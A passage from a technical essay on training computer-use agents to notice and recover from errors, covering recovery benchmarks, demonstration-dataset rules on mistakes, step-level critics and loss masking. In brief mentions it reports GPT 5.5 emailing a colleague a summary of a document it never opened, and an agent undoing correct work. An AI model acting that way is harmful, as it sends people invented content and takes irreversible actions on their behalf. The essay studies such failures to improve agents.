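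Without the instruction, and given two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the earlier state in 27.0% of the short cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.9%, and EvoCUA-32B in 0.9%. The instruction raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the agents and two benchmarks. These agents can therefore undo more than they do without the instruction, at least when someone has told them that they need to undo something and which state to return to.

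This tests backtracking rather than full recovery. An agent that corrects the mistake and continues the task fails if it has moved past the target screen when its steps run out. That probably partly explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 27.0% to 6.4% when it had ten steps instead of two. A takeover test that scores the finished task doesn't have this problem.

Bang and colleagues also found that EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two open models trained heavily on computer tasks, gained less from the instruction than the general-purpose models. They suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's existing ability to recover. If so, that would count against clean recordings. But they compared different models rather than the same model trained on different data, and on CUA-Recovery-Test EvoCUA-32B noticed more of its own errors than Kimi-K3 did.

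### Reading the scores with care

A model judges whether the agent noticed an error. GUI-RobustEval uses Qwen3-VL-Plus, which also has the highest awareness score in the table and is developed by the company Bu and colleagues work for. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 samples from three agents and found at least 96% agreement for each agent, including 97% on Qwen3-VL-Plus's own output, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its high score. Hu and colleagues checked their completion judge against people on 80 tasks. It agreed on 75 and was too strict on the other five, but they report no such check for their awareness judge.

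Even a perfect judge can only read what the agent writes, so an agent that writes out its reasoning at length has more chances to be credited with noticing an error than one that writes little and presses Undo. On GUI-RobustEval, GUI-Owl-7B was credited with noticing 5.9% of the errors but completed 28.7% of the tasks at depth 0.

Agents describe their actions in different formats, so before replaying a run, both groups translate it into a common format and then into that of the agent taking over. Bu and colleagues point out that this translation is the same at every depth, so the decline measured for any one agent remains valid. Comparisons between agents are less reliable because the translation may hurt some agents' performance more than others'. On GUI-RobustEval, an agent may also inherit errors it would never have made. CUA-Recovery-Test avoids this by giving each agent its own failures,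 but then no two agents face the same states, and a strong agent's failures may be on harder tasks.

It also leaves few cases for the best agents. Of the 2,250 states, GPT 5.5 supplied 69 and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 139, spread over six depths. The highest awareness rate, 44.0%, could be 11 states out of 25. With samples this small, differences between depths are unreliable. From depth 20 to depth 25, for example, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) and completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the symptoms accumulate while the screenshot of the original mistake drops out of the agent's 20-screenshot memory. That is plausible, but the states also change with depth. The designers skip a takeover point if the run ends before it or the error has already become evident, which cuts the number of states from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth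 25 and leaves the errors that stay hidden longest.

The most important selection happens earlier, because both benchmarks are built from failed runs, and Hu and colleagues define the root cause as an action that the agent did not undo. If an agent fixes nine slips out of ten, the test includes only the tenth. Its scores therefore can't be used as the toy model's chance of getting back on course, which applies to every slip. Some of the damage may also be irreparable. In one failure, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a summary of a document it had never opened, and no later action can unsend that email.

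A builder comparing two training sets can avoid several of these difficulties by giving both models the same takeover states. Two further conditions would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the models start from the same point in the task with no error in the history, which measures how hard the remaining work is. In the second, the builder uses a prompt written by Hu and colleagues to warn the models that the earlier steps contain serious errors, without saying where. If the warning helps a great deal, the model's main weakness is noticing errors. The cost is modest compared with that of model training. Bu and colleagues spent about $400 and seven working days building their 1,216 cases, and Hu and colleagues estimate $1.41 for each takeover by GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, plus about $120 to judge one agent at one depth.

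## What to ask of demonstrators and what the recorder keeps

Demonstrators' mistakes can teach recovery only if they reach the training set. Whether they do depends on what the builder tells the demonstrators and on the recording software, which may drop a mistake before anyone decides whether to keep it.

### When one mistake spoiled the example

The demand for faultless demonstrations is older than today's agents. In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task once or a few times and software works out a program that repeats it. SMARTedit, a text editor that worked this way, used each new example to narrow down the programs the user might have in mind. A mistake could leave no program that fit the examples, and the editor then made no predictions. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, reports that the user's only option was to start over. In a system that learns to black out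 part of an image, drawing the second rectangle one pixel off can be enough to cause this kind of failure.

Lau also describes CoScripter, which recorded web tasks as a plain-text list of steps, so a user could correct a wrong step by editing the text.

These systems had to learn from a handful of examples because users would rarely supply more. A computer-use agent usually trains on hundreds or thousands of recordings, so a stray wrong step shifts its learned probabilities only slightly, and builders can tolerate some mistakes.

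### The rules in six datasets

Collectors of recordings still disagree about how many mistakes to accept. For phones, *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a very large general collection, *AMEX* (Chai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller one with longer tasks, and *OmniGUI* (2026) is a set for testing agents. For desktops, *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) used a few hundred recordings to train the agent PC Agent-E, while AgentNet has tens of thousands. *TEC* (2026) records people answering questions by searching the web.

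| Dataset | Recordings | Rule on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | Act naturally, but avoid unrelated clicks and unnecessary scrolling |
| AMEX | About 3,000 | Act naturally; errors and wrong steps are acceptable |
| OmniGUI | 709 | Experts carry out the intended route, which serves as the optimal answer |
| AgentNet | 22,625 | Steps need not all be correct |
| PC Agent-E | 312 | Demonstrators discard unsatisfactory recordings, then filters remove erroneous steps or whole recordings |
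| TEC | 5,370 attempts at 58 questions | After a wrong answer, watch a replay, write a diagnosis and a plan, and try again |

Wang and colleagues write that projects before AgentNet required "gold" recordings with every step correct, and argue that this limits a model's ability to detect and recover from errors. They name no examples, and Android in the Wild had a milder rule. But many earlier datasets left little room for mistakes anyway, because their tasks were short. Wang and colleagues count an average of 5.5 steps per task in AndroidControl, a phone dataset, and 7.3 in Mind2Web, a web dataset, compared with 18.6 in AgentNet. GUI Odyssey, whose phone tasks span several apps, is an exception at 15.3.

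Rawles and colleagues told their demonstrators, "Imagine a friend is asking you to perform the task on their phone." People are unlikely to poke around in a friend's phone, so the prompt probably discourages exploration more than it prevents slips. They also started each task from a random screen, which may help more with recovery because the demonstrator first had to find the way to the right place. The recordings therefore contain routes back from unhelpful screens without a wrong step for the model to copy, but they don't show anyone noticing an error.

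Asking people to avoid irrelevant clicks did not make the recordings error-free. Chai and colleagues hired people to check a sample of the test data from Android in the Wild. Excluding repeated screens, the checkers accepted 81% of the recorded actions in recordings where the researchers' own agent had scored badly, and 93% in a sample of the rest. In the first group, they accepted 86% of the agent's actions, so they judged the agent correct more often than the recordings it was scored against. In some recordings, demonstrators repeated useless actions, and in others they marked a task complete when it wasn't.

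AMEX took the opposite approach because Chai and colleagues had noticed that agents trained on existing datasets struggled to return to an earlier page. They blamed a shortage of Back presses in the training data. They report that AMEX has more of them but give no count, and none of their experiments isolates the effect of allowing mistakes. Adding AMEX to the training data raised their agent's accuracy on Android in the Wild from 76.3% to 78.7%, but it also added descriptions of nearly 300,000 screen elements. The test was also offline, so it couldn't measure recovery.

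TEC requires the most of its demonstrators. They write their own diagnoses of what went wrong, which a screen recording lacks. But the platform tells them when an answer is wrong, so the retries don't show how people notice errors on their own.

### AgentNet's rule and AgentNet's guide

AgentNet's annotators chose their own tasks from a list of around 200 applications and websites, with YouTube tutorials for inspiration. The tasks were supposed to take more than 15 steps. Reviewers rejected any with fewer than five and graded the rest as ok, good or excellent according to how clear, varied and complex they were. None of these criteria covers whether each step was right, and a minimum length gives people no reason to remove a detour. The work involved 634 people, lasted six months and cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task, excluding the cost of adding written reasoning.

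Demonstrators who choose their own tasks and software presumably pick things they know how to do. AgentNet's errors are mostly misclicks, typos and wrong menus, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the demonstrators knowing the goal. A builder who wants recordings of dead ends would have to assign unfamiliar software to some demonstrators and pay for slower work.

XLANG Lab's *Annotation Pipeline*, the manual for the AgentNet recorder, is stricter than the rule in the paper. It tells annotators to avoid unnecessary actions and, after recording, to go through the list and delete every action that someone repeating the task could do without. The manual is undated and may not be the version that AgentNet's annotators used. If it is, they didn't follow it thoroughly, since Hu and colleagues still found many mistakes in the dataset.

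Pay could also discourage mistakes. AgentNet's page for workers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, offered £2 for a first recording and a £1.50 bonus for good quality. A worker who had read the guide could reasonably conclude that a visible mistake might cost them the bonus.

Deleting steps doesn't always produce a clean recording. In the eleven-step export task, the guide's rule leaves five actions, one of which is to select all and retype "March". The screenshot before the retyping still shows "Mrach" in the name box, so the recording shows the correction but not the step that introduced the typo. A model may still learn something useful from this, since real name boxes often contain a default name.

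### What a strict rule buys and what it costs

Recordings without mistakes work best as references for scoring agents. OmniGUI, for example, needs one reference route per task. Wang and colleagues accepted mistakes in their training data but not in AgentNetBench, the offline test they made from 100 AgentNet tasks. Reviewers removed redundant actions from those tasks and added other valid actions at each step. A builder can likewise keep mistakes for training and clean a small part of the data for testing.

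Recordings are also easier to check when only correct steps are accepted, because a reviewer can reject a recording at the first wrong one. If mistakes are allowed, the reviewer has to keep following what the person does after each mistake and confirm that the repair worked. The PC Agent-E team had demonstrators discard their own bad recordings, applied its filters, and saw no need for further checks.

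PC Agent-E also gives a reason against relying on human mistakes to teach recovery. Training on the 312 cleaned recordings alone raised the base model's success rate from 14.9% to 17.2% on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose nine alternative actions, with reasoning, for every recorded step, and with these added to the training data, success rose to 36.0%. In tasks that only the trained agent had solved, the team found better planning, including better checking and self-correction. Claude's instructions had asked it to judge whether its previous action had worked and, if it hadn't, to consider a misclick as a possible cause. The team did not measure recovery separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better recovery.

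The published figures don't clearly show that strict collection is slower, though it should be, because people redo or discard work. AgentNet's annotators recorded about ten tasks an hour. PC Agent-E's two annotators took about three minutes per task, but their tasks had about half as many steps. Both work out to roughly 20 seconds per step. The comparison is rough because the software and tasks differ.

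For long tasks the difference must become large. Suppose a demonstrator slips on 2% of steps and starts again after every slip until one recording is faultless. For a task of n steps, the expected number of steps performed is

(0.98⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.02

If a demonstrator has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step and starts over after every mistake, a 19-step task, about the AgentNet average, takes an expected 23 steps, including restarts. A 100-step task takes about 330, and a 300-step task, roughly the length of those in OSWorld 2.0, takes more than 21,000. The 2% is only an illustration, but restarting until a 300-step recording is faultless would be impractical at any plausible error rate. The dataset builder has to accept mistakes in such recordings, edit them out, or break the task into short pieces.

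Training mostly on short recordings may hurt an agent's performance when it is allowed more steps. When the PC Agent-E team raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, their agent's success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because it failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo correct work. The team attributes this to the training recordings, over 90% of which had 15 steps or fewer. But the recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of the base model, which had not been trained on them, also fell, from 14.9% to 11.9%.

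### Mistakes that the recorder removes

PC Agent-E's recordings came from PC Tracker, a program that condenses typing as it records. *PC Agent* (2024), which introduced the program, gives the example of a person who types "Hello" with nine key actions, including a switch to capitals and the correction of an error. PC Tracker stores these as one action, "type text: Hello", so the error and its correction are lost before any editor sees the recording.

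With such a recorder, whether "Mrach" stays in the recording depends on how the person corrects it. If they press Backspace four times and type "arch", the recording contains one correct action. If they press Ctrl+A and retype the whole name, the key combination probably ends the first typing action, so the misspelling is recorded as a separate step.

Android in the Wild probably misses some typing corrections too. Demonstrators typed into a separate field beside the emulated phone, and the log holds the text, so a typo fixed before submission probably left no trace. AgentNet also merges consecutive key presses, but it has a separate action for pressing a single key, so the merged log may or may not keep a Backspace. Some typos remain, since Hu and colleagues list them among the dataset's errors. Anyone who needs typing corrections from AgentNet should check a few recordings first.

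Losing typing corrections does little harm if the agent seldom misspells words, but losing failed clicks could do more. PC Tracker's clean-up removes "meaningless clicks" and repeated waits because they burden the model and interfere with writing the reasoning for each step. Some of those clicks may be failed ones, which an agent needs to see to learn to stop clicking a button that doesn't respond. PC Agent reports that its agent, trained on 133 recordings, had a limited ability to recover from mistakes, though with so little training data the filter can't be the only cause.

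Some of the details that recorders discard aren't needed. AgentNet keeps only the start and end points of a mouse movement before a click, so if someone moves the pointer towards Edit and then turns to File, the recording doesn't show the hesitation. This doesn't matter, because the person corrected themselves before doing anything and the program's state never changed. The recording should still show someone scrolling too far and back again, because AgentNet merges only scrolls in the same direction.

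Rewriting the task description can also hide a mistake. PC Tracker lets demonstrators change the task after they finish, to match what they did. Someone who was supposed to export a PDF but saved a second spreadsheet could change the task to "Save a copy of this sheet". Every step would then be right, and the recording would be good training data for the new task, but it would no longer show an unnoticed error. AgentNet's annotators also write the description after recording, though they usually have a task in mind from the start.

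The recorder can avoid all these losses by storing the raw events and recomputing the tidy list of actions later. PC Tracker, which saves full-resolution screenshots with its events, uses at most a gigabyte for an hour of intensive use, and key presses add very little. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because a raw log contains passwords and sentences that people typed and then chose to delete.

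### Recording people at their ordinary work

A builder can record people's ordinary computer use instead of assigning them tasks. PC Tracker has a mode for this, and an hour of continuous use produces around 2,000 events. Mistakes then occur at their natural rate and on files that matter to the person, and people notice some of them only much later. Instructions to paid annotators are unlikely to reproduce these conditions.

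Mistakes are hard to identify in recordings where nobody has stated the task, because a step is only wrong relative to a task. Even the SketchUp designers who knew what users were building couldn't tell what had gone wrong in nearly half the clips they watched. The PC Agent developers suggest using recordings without a stated task for general pre-training, or inferring the person's intentions afterwards. Inferred intentions are least reliable where the person made a mistake, because the mistaken steps point to the wrong goal.

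*UI-Mate* (2026) adds recordings of real workflows to runs by existing agents, because those runs favour tasks that agents can already do. It replaces screenshots that show the pointer already on its target or a window only half drawn. A model then writes the reasoning for each step without changing the person's action. This protects correct actions, but the model has to invent a reason for any wrong click that reaches this stage.

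Privacy is harder to protect when people record their own work than when they perform assigned tasks. AgentNet's recorder uploads a recording only if the annotator chooses to, and reviewers reject any recording that contains private information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for informed consent excludes people who decline once they understand the risks. In an office, the recordings would also capture messages from coworkers who haven't agreed to be recorded.

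### Instructions to give demonstrators

A builder who wants to collect natural mistakes with their repairs, and to identify them later, could give demonstrators these instructions. No experiment has tested the instructions as a set.

1. Before you start, write down what the finished result should be, and don't change it afterwards. If you end up doing something else, add a second description. A fixed goal makes it possible to say which steps were wrong. The price is more recordings that end in failure, which need their own label.

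2. Work as you normally would, and don't make mistakes on purpose. Real mistakes come with real repairs, but people who know the software will mostly supply slips. Unfamiliar tasks produce more dead ends and take longer.

3. If you go wrong, keep recording, fix the problem the way you would at work, and carry on. This preserves the detour and the way back. It also makes recordings longer and puts wrong actions into the data, which someone will have to mark.

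4. Open the finished file or page and check it before you stop. People then find some errors many steps after making them, as agents need to. The check adds steps to every recording, including those with nothing to find.

5. When you review the recording, flag unnecessary steps instead of deleting them. A builder can remove flagged steps later but can't restore deleted ones. Flagging takes the demonstrator about as long as deleting, and leaves a less tidy file.

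6. Begin from whatever screen is open. The agent sees more starting points and more ways to reach the right program, at the cost of a few steps that have little to do with the task.

7. Use the test accounts provided, and stop if anything private appears. Test accounts make it safe to record a message sent to the wrong person. People may be less careful with them than with their own mail, so their mistakes there may be less typical.

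If the builder pays a bonus for quality, the terms should state that a mistake the demonstrator fully corrects counts as good work. Otherwise people will restart after each mistake without saying so, and the dataset will contain only their best attempts.

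## Marking wrong steps and writing down the correction

Demonstrators who follow these instructions leave their mistakes in the recording. AgentNet contains about 420,000 steps, and the raw data doesn't mark which ones are wrong. Wang and colleagues accept mistakes as long as they can later identify and use them. To do both, they prompt a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in three separate roles.

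### Reflector, generator and summarizer

The reflector examines one step at a time, using the screenshots from before and after the action, the action written as code, and the reasoning drafted for the step. If it finds the step correct, it describes what changed on the screen. If it finds the step incorrect or redundant, it explains why, and the model does not train on that step.

A recording shows what a person did but not why, so the generator writes reasoning that could have led to each recorded action. Its input includes the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the reflector's notes on those actions. Wang and colleagues also draw a red marker where the person clicked and add an enlarged image of that spot, because coordinates alone don't identify a button. The reasoning has three layers: a description of the screen, a thought that reviews progress and plans the next move, and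 a short statement of the action. The reflector checks that statement against the screen and the code.

The summarizer takes the whole recording, makes the demonstrator's loose task description precise, and scores the recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the goal. Wang and colleagues list the summarizer last, but a builder could run it first and give the reflector the precise description, since the description determines which steps count as wrong.

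The written reasoning costs about $0.60 per task, or three cents a step.

### The "March.pdf" recording with reasoning attached

In the eleven-step export recording, a good reflector would mark steps 1, 4 and 8 as incorrect. The table shows, in invented wording, what the pipeline might then attach to the steps that follow them.

| Step | Reflector's note on the previous step | Reasoning the model learns to write | Action |
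|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opened the Edit menu, which has no export command | "I opened Edit, but exporting belongs under File. I'll close this menu first." | Press Escape |
| 5 | Opened the Save As window, whose format list has no PDF | "Save As only offers spreadsheet formats. Nothing has been saved yet, so I'll cancel and look for an export command." | Click Cancel |
| 9 | Typed "Mrach", but the task requires "March" | "The name box contains a typing error. I'll select the whole name and replace it." | Select all and retype "March" |

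Steps 1, 4 and 8 stay in the history the model reads, so later reasoning can refer to them, but the model is never trained to produce them.

The real text is much longer. In one AgentNet example, a person has copied a word from a document and switched to a search page, and the next action is a click on the search box. The reasoning for that click is about 300 words long and includes an observation that the box still contains "gpt", a list of the stages completed and remaining, and a prediction that the cursor will appear in the box.

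The pipeline can also lose part of what the model should learn from a mistake. In many programs, clicking File closes an open Edit menu, so the reflector could reasonably call the Escape at step 2 redundant. The model would then not train on any action for the screen with the wrong menu open. The history also leaves out earlier reasoning, so at step 7 the model can see that someone chose Save As and cancelled, but not why. It can learn the reason only if the generator repeats it at that step.

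### What the written reasoning adds

Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on about 27,000 recordings as bare pairs of screens and actions, and it completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 18.5% when trained on the same number of recordings with the full method. Besides the reasoning, the full method covers how the model reads its history and what other data goes into training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

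A narrower experiment used Qwen2-VL-7B and 17,000 recordings. The model completed 15.3% of the tasks with the long reflective reasoning, compared with 11.5% with shorter reasoning in the style of Aguvis, an earlier computer-use agent. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the gain comes from better self-correction.

That may be right, but the experiment changed the reasoning at every step, including steps nowhere near a mistake. The long reasoning also includes more planning, along with recall of earlier steps and a prediction of each action's result. Both models learned from recordings that contained human mistakes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of those mistakes. It is also unclear whether the model with short reasoning trained on the steps the reflector had rejected. If it did, some of the gain comes from dropping bad steps.

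Other results from the same work suggest that the format of the reasoning matters a good deal by itself. Training only on the thought and the action statement, instead of a mixture of all three formats, reduced success from 18.5% to 13.1%, a bigger change than the 3.8 points from reflective reasoning. At test time, an agent that wrote only the short action statement had nowhere to note a mistake, yet it still completed 16.9% of the tasks, compared with 18.5% when it also wrote out a thought. However, those runs stopped after 15 steps, which leaves little time to recover from mistakes. The benchmark is also noisy. Three runs of OpenCUA-7B with the same limit ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

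Bu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the human mistakes. They kept the training set at 100,000 steps and replaced a tenth of AgentNet's ordinary steps with steps whose reasoning reflects on a person's error. The success rate on OSWorld rose by 0.8 points, to 16.1%.

### How often automatic critics are right

If the reflector misjudges a step, a model trained on its reflection learns the wrong lesson. Wang and colleagues do not report the reflector's accuracy. The closest evidence comes from critics, which are models that judge agents' individual steps.

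Bu and colleagues use two critics to filter training data. The plan critic receives the task, the history, the current screen and the proposed action, and judges whether the action is possible and likely to help. The execution critic receives the screens before and after the action and judges whether it had the intended effect. On 200 steps from agent runs, the plan critic agreed with human experts 88.7% of the time and the execution critic 90.6%.

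The execution critic would be almost useless on the "March.pdf" recording, because each action produced the expected result. Clicking Edit opened the Edit menu, choosing Save As opened the Save As window, and typing "Mrach" put "Mrach" in the box. An agent usually states its intention before it acts, so a critic can compare the intention with the result. The recording has no such statement, and an intention that the generator infers from a click will always match that click. The plan critic can check each step against the task, so it could catch the Edit menu and the misspelling. It might miss the Save As mistake, because the missing PDF option only becomes visible afterwards.

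A critic that is 90% accurate still marks many correct steps as wrong when most steps are correct. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and the critic judges 90% of both right and wrong steps correctly. Out of 1,000 steps, it would mark 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its marks would be false. It would misjudge about two steps in an average AgentNet recording. If its errors are independent, only one recording in seven would have no misjudged steps.

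Critics do worse on OS-Critic Bench, which *OS-Oracle* (2025) introduced. Experts judge each proposed action in the benchmark and accept valid ones that depart from the reference recording. On the web tasks, OS-Oracle's own critic was right 62.2% of the time, and *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports 65.6% for a newer critic. Across the whole benchmark, the newer critic wrongly rejected only 1.9% of actions, but its other published scores imply that it approved most of the wrong ones. Rarely rejecting valid actions suits a critic that interrupts a working agent, but a builder who used this critic to mark recordings would train on most of the errors.

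### Errors that look fine on the next screen

Suppose someone copying an invoice into a spreadsheet enters a price of 51 instead of 15. The cell changes from empty to 51, which is what typing 51 should do. Ten steps later the total doesn't match the invoice, so the person goes back and corrects the price. A reflector that compares the screens before and after each action would probably mark the original entry as correct. It might even mark the correction as the error, since the correction overwrites a value already marked as correct.

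Hu and colleagues found in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* that 78.1% of the agent errors in their data surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. The execution critic's 90.6% agreement with human experts doesn't show whether it catches such errors, because the experts also judged execution from the next screenshot. Both could agree that entering 51 had worked and miss the error.

Bu and colleagues found that errors in existing training data, including AgentNet, mostly become visible immediately. A reflector that checks the next screen should therefore do better on human recordings than on agent runs. However, long office tasks will contain more errors that are discovered late than AgentNet does.

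To catch those, a builder can give the reflector the whole recording and have it work backwards from each correction. When the person changes 51 to 15, the reflector looks for the step that entered 51. Each mark needs to record both the step that went wrong and the first screen that reveals the error. The generator should mention the error only from that screen onwards. If it writes "I entered the wrong price" immediately after the entry, the model learns to announce errors without evidence.

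### Exploration and checking

OpenCUA's reflector rejects redundant steps as well as incorrect ones, and Bu and colleagues instruct their plan critic to reject redundant actions. Steps that only gather information can look redundant because they change nothing, such as opening a menu to see what it contains and then closing it, or opening the finished PDF to make sure it is the right sheet. If a builder asks demonstrators to check their work, the pipeline could therefore remove those checks from the training data, even though agents badly need to learn that habit.

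Using more than two labels for steps would help. *Beyond Binary* (2026) sorts actions into four levels. In one example, the task is to find OpenAI on YouTube and subscribe, and the agent is already on the channel's page. Of 36 possible actions, two are optimal, six are roundabout but still lead to a subscription, four hit similar-looking controls that don't help, and 24 are unrelated to the task. A critic limited to "right" and "wrong" would have to give the six roundabout actions the same label as either the optimal actions or the useless ones.

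For human recordings, "exploring" and "checking" would be useful labels in addition to "wrong", so that the builder can decide separately whether to train on each. Bu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they select reflective reasoning. They count a thought only if it identifies an earlier action as wrong and proposes a correction, which excludes thoughts that only call an earlier step unnecessary.

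### Rules and human reviewers

For coding agents, the terminal reports many errors. The paper *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses text patterns to find error messages and marks the response that triggered each one. It exempts errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests, where a failure may be what the agent needs to see. *Let It Flow* (2025), which covers coding and other tool-using agents, marks every turn in which a tool call fails. These rules take almost no computation and produce the same marks every time, but they find only the errors that software reports, so they would miss the mistake in the "March.pdf" recording, which contains no error message.

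In graphical programs, a builder could use a different kind of rule, marking the step before every Escape, Cancel or Undo, and any text that the person replaces right after typing it. This would catch all three wrong steps in the example, but it would also mark every menu that someone opened out of curiosity, and it would miss the price of 51. I would use such rules to choose steps for closer review and leave the final label to a better judge.

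The person who made the recording is the best judge of what they intended. When they flag unnecessary steps, they can say, for example, whether they opened the Edit menu on purpose. Their answers need a fixed format, and work on agent runs offers examples. In *CUADebug* (2026), experts recorded the evidence, a correction and their confidence for each root cause. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) stores a stronger model's score and rationale for every step.

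Reviewers also need the option to leave a step unresolved. *ROSS* (2026) uses a model to locate the faulty part of a step in an agent's run, then applies automatic consistency checks. If any step is still unresolved after a limited number of retries, *ROSS* keeps the whole run out of training.

### Auditing a sample of the marks

People should check a sample of the marks, however they were produced. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a good procedure, although its automatic judge scores whole runs rather than individual steps. Three annotators rescored 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each of 16 applications, without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed with the judge 97.0% of the time, after weighting the two groups by how common each is in the full data. Deciding whether a task succeeded is probably easier than deciding whether a click was a mistake, so a builder should expect lower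 agreement on steps.

The weighting matters even more for steps, because wrong ones are rare. Suppose the reflector marks 8% of all steps as wrong, and auditors examine 300 marked and 300 unmarked steps:

| Group | Share of all steps | Wrong according to auditors | Wrong steps as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 8% | 240 of 300 | 6.4% |
| Unmarked | 92% | 9 of 300 | 2.8% |

Within the sample, the reflector found 240 of the 249 wrong steps, or 96%. In the dataset as a whole, it found 6.4 out of every 9.2, or about 70%. The 70% figure is uncertain because it depends on the nine wrong steps the reflector missed in the sample. Sampling error in the unmarked group alone could put it anywhere from about 55% to 83%, so extra auditing time is best spent on unmarked steps.

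The auditors should watch each recording to the end before they judge a step. If they see only the neighbouring screens, they will miss the same late errors as the reflector. Two people should judge each step separately, with "unclear" as a permitted answer, because how often they disagree shows how much accuracy anyone could expect from a model. They should also check the generated reasoning for claims that the screens up to that point don't support.

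Corrections should be sampled separately. In a dataset this large, it matters little if the reflector wrongly rejects some ordinary clicks, but a wrongly rejected Cancel or Undo may be the only example of how to leave a particular window.

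## Whether to keep, cut or mask wrong steps in training

Once wrong steps are marked, the training code can still train on them, delete them, or mask their loss. Loss masking leaves the steps in the history but does not train the model to produce them. OpenCUA masks the steps its reflector rejects.

### The loss functions, applied to "March.pdf"

Let hᵢ stand for everything the model reads before it chooses action aᵢ: the instruction, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen. A builder who keeps everything minimises the usual sum over all the steps:

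L(keep) = −Σ log P(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Masking adds a weight mᵢ, which is 0 at a wrong step and 1 at every other step:

L(mask) = −Σ mᵢ log P(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The wrong step drops out of the sum but stays in the histories of the later steps. Cutting removes the step from the sum and from the histories:

L(cut) = −Σ log P(aᵢ | h′ᵢ)

Here the sum covers only the remaining steps, and h′ᵢ is the history without the deleted steps. A builder can cut only the wrong steps or cut whole detours, including the corrections. The options apply to the eleven-step export recording as follows.

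| Treatment | Steps the model reads | Actions it learns to produce | Wrong actions among them | Corrections among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Cut the wrong steps | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Cut whole detours | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the wrong steps | 11 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Cutting only the wrong steps leaves the same eight target actions as masking, but the history no longer makes sense. The first action is now Escape, although no action has opened a menu. Opening the File menu then seems to bring up the Save As window, and "Mrach" appears in the name box without anyone typing it. Someone who replayed the eight actions in a real spreadsheet would look for a Cancel button that wasn't there. A model that reads only the current screen would be unaffected, because its training pairs would be identical either way, but a model that reads the history could learn false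 lessons about what each action does.

Cutting whole detours, and correcting the typed name, gives the five-step version, which contains no recovery.

Masking can leave the model without an example of the right choice at the point where the person went wrong. The recording shows the File menu open twice, but only the second time has a target, so the model learns to choose Export after cancelling Save As but not what to choose the first time. Clean recordings of similar tasks will usually supply the missing example. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake at the same point, though, there may be no correct example left. The builder could then copy the target from step 7, "choose Export as PDF", to step 4, where the screen is the same, and leave the recorded history unchanged. No published comparison of keeping, cutting and masking appears to include this variant.

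### Where a mask should start and stop

In the "March.pdf" recording, each correction comes straight after the error, so it's obvious which steps to mask. A twenty-step dead end is harder, because the mask has to cover every step until the person turns back. If the builder masks only the first wrong step, the other nineteen still count toward the training loss, and the model learns to keep going after that mistake.

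Masking only the wrong step also causes a problem when the person never corrects the error. Suppose the person types the name "Mrach" instead of "March", clicks Save and ends the task. If the builder masks only the typing, the model still trains on clicking Save and finishing while the wrong name is on the screen, so it learns to overlook the error. The builder can avoid this by masking the error and everything after it, or by using only the part of the recording before it.

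It is unclear how to treat the steps between an error and its correction when the person finds the error late. If someone enters a price of 51 instead of 15 and corrects it ten steps later, the steps in between are useful work, but they also show someone carrying on with a wrong price in the sheet. A reasonable rule, which no experiment has tested, would be to train on those steps if the model couldn't have spotted the error from the screens it reads, and to mask them if it could.

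### How mistakes in the data could become habits

Behaviour cloning trains a model to make mistakes as often as people do. Suppose that on their first visit to the File menu, ten people in a hundred wrongly choose Save As and the other ninety choose Export. Masking the mistakes leaves only the ninety correct choices as targets, so the model's probability of choosing Export moves towards 100% instead of 90%.

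The model could also learn the detour as part of the task. In the recording, the person opens Save As, cancels, and returns to the File menu before choosing Export, and the unmasked loss doesn't distinguish the useful steps from the rest. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, where Lauffer and colleagues found that loops in the training data could do severe damage. Nobody appears to have measured whether training on human detours makes computer-use agents take more steps.

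The third worry is that the agent learns to make mistakes and then fix them routinely. If every "Mrach" in a set of recordings is followed by "March" and a finished task, the error looks like part of the procedure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happened in models they trained on maths problems with errors inserted in the solutions. When each sentence of a solution had a one in two chance of an inserted error, the trained models went wrong and backtracked two to four times per problem, and masking reduced the number. When the chance was one in five, they did so fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even without masking. At that rate, a twelve-sentence training solution would contain three inserted errors on average, so the models made far fewer mistakes than their training data contained.

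The harm from such a habit depends on how easily the agent can correct the mistake. An agent that chooses Save As one time in ten and always cancels wastes three steps each time it does so, or 0.3 steps per export on average. An agent that emails the wrong file one time in ten can't undo the mistake with later steps.

### Coding agents gain a little from masking

*SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared keeping, cutting and masking errors in training coding agents. Claude models repaired bugs in real software projects, and the researchers kept only the successful runs. Those runs still contained failed steps, such as invalid tool calls, which the Claude models then corrected. The researchers trained a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model on up to 4,096 runs in three ways: keeping every response, cutting each turn that contained an error, and masking the errors.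 They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

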